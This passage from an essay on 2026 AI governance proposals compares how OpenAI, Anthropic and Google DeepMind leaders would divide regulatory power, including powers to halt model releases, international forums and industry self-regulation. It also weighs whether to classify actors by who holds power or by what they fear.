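| September 2026 | Appeal at the UN | Countries, through national and international standards | Developers should hold back; countries would verify |
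| November 2026 | Agreement on limits | AI labs, by agreement | Not stated |

OpenAI's answers on who should make the rules are mostly compatible. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, describes American laws as groundwork for a global framework led by the United States. In another statement, OpenAI asks for mandatory federal requirements, supports four California bills until Congress acts, and promises voluntary standards with other labs. All of these could be in force at once, and the company presents some as temporary.

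OpenAI's support for a power to stop a model has weakened. The authority it proposed in 2023 could restrict deployment, while CAISI could not. OpenAI can reply that the 2023 proposal was about superintelligence and the blueprint is about the next few models, but the blueprint also reports early signs of recursive self-improvement, which suggests that the systems OpenAI worried about in 2023 are closer. In 2023 OpenAI also expected individual countries to try out parts of the international agency's job first. The blueprint was a natural place to try out the power to block a release, but it rules that power out. Because it leaves room for CAISI to take on new responsibilities later, OpenAI has retreated from its 2023 position without flatly contradicting it.

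The proposals are harder to reconcile on the pace of AI development. In June the company wanted to decide the pace through democratic processes. In July, Altman said on a visit to Capitol Hill that he supported legislation to slow AI down, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to make such decisions. The November post asks labs to agree on limits among themselves and, as Faisal notes, mentions no role for governments. The post does say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but an agreement among a few companies would hardly meet that requirement.

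Altman seems to have pursued the UN appeal and a pact with other labs at the same time. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes an interview in which he hinted at a safety pact among AI companies eleven days before he spoke in New York. The dates therefore don't support the explanation that he turned to the other labs after the UN appeal failed. An agreement among companies could start sooner than a law and end when one passed. It would probably still need the government's help with antitrust law, and the June blueprint includes a request for legal certainty that would let developers work together on safety.

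There is some evidence that OpenAI fits its statements to its audience. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane suggested a global body that China might join when reporters asked him about the US-China summit in May. Three weeks later, in a document for American policymakers, the company wrote about cooperation among democratic nations. In July it signed a letter supporting open weights, while its researchers helped shape a petition for tools to slow AI development. A person can support both, as Buterin does, but Axios saw Altman as trying to take both sides of the debate.

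Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that critics had been harsher in April, when they called OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI's support for specific California bills counts against that charge, because a company that wanted no regulation would have little reason to help them pass. But this support doesn't show that OpenAI would accept a regulator able to stop one of its models.

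OpenAI's position has changed most since 2023 on whether to build superintelligence at all. In 2023, Altman and Brockman thought that preventing it might take a global surveillance regime, so people had to "get it right". They now write that they would rather never build it than surrender control of humanity's future. OpenAI therefore belongs with those who would entrust superintelligence to no one, but only if nobody can build it safely.

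A coder can therefore record private ownership, development and release with some confidence, and public rule-making with slightly less. The entry for who has the power to stop a model should stay blank for November, because OpenAI's latest proposal doesn't assign that power to anyone.

### Washington's role in three plans

In 2026 the heads of three leading developers each published a plan: Amodei on June 10, Altman in the Financial Times on July 1, and Hassabis on July 14. All three wanted the United States to set the terms, so they look alike in a classification by holder, but they wanted the country to do quite different things.

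| | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing body used as a model | Federal Aviation Administration | IAEA, along with aviation and financial standards | FINRA |
| What Washington would do | Block or withdraw dangerous models | Lead an international forum | Supervise a body that industry funds |
| When the plan becomes binding | Immediately | When countries and companies want access to American models | After a voluntary period |
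| Penalty for ignoring it | The government stops the release | Loss of access to frontier models and markets | None at first; later, exclusion from the US market |

The plans differ most in what happens when a model fails a test. Amodei would have a federal agency stop the release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described this as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Under Hassabis's plan, nobody could stop the release during the voluntary period. After that, the standards body would decide, and federal officials would not necessarily review the model themselves.

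Altman's plan is less clear about this. He wrote that his forum would make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". He also wanted it to govern the labs and protect them from commercial pressure to race. Losing access would hurt a country that depends on American models much more than it would hurt OpenAI, which has its own models, unless the forum could also shut OpenAI out of foreign markets. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside data centers. If his forum worked alongside OpenAI's June blueprint, Washington would have more power over foreign governments than over OpenAI's next release.

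The threat to withhold American models also became somewhat weaker within weeks. In late July, the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose weights anyone could download, reached the frontier. A country that can run a comparable model on its own computers has less reason to join Altman's forum. Amodei responded to the Chinese models by calling for tighter controls on chips and distillation, which would protect the American lead that Altman's plan relies on.

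Each plan relies on the US government in a different way. Amodei's requires the most trust in federal officials, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted his company. Hassabis's requires officials to supervise well but lets them leave the technical work to others. Altman's requires them to lead other countries in setting common rules, a role Kratsios turned down at the UN. Hassabis came closest to getting what he wanted, because in July the White House reviewed a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Lawfare. The White House then settled for audits by company boards.

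### The case against sorting by holder

The three plans all give Washington a leading role, but one would let it ban a model, another would have it supervise a private body, and the third would have it chair a forum. These differences illustrate an objection to classifying people by holder at all, since knowing what a holder may do seems more useful than knowing who it is.

People's fears may also be a better guide to their positions. Axios sorted the summer's manifestos by the danger each author had in mind. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, feared that a few gatekeepers would control AI, so they defended open weights. Amodei and more than a thousand employees of frontier labs feared that dangerous capabilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them, so they wanted ways to restrict or slow AI. Unlike a list of preferred institutions, these fears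 also show what evidence might change people's minds.

Sorting actors by what they fear has some of the same problems. At the UN, Altman named two main dangers, losing control to AI and concentrating its power in too few hands, so he would need two labels here too. People with the same fear can also disagree about who should control AI. Amodei and the researchers who drafted an agreement to halt AI development both worry about losing control of it. Amodei would let companies keep building under an American regulator, while the researchers would have a coalition of states forbid frontier training.

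People who agree on what to do can still disagree about who should decide. Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's September call to slow AI down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public, so Amodei, its chief executive, had a large financial interest in how fast everyone else moved. Classifying people by what they fear would put Karpf and Amodei together, even though they disagree about how much power Amodei should have.
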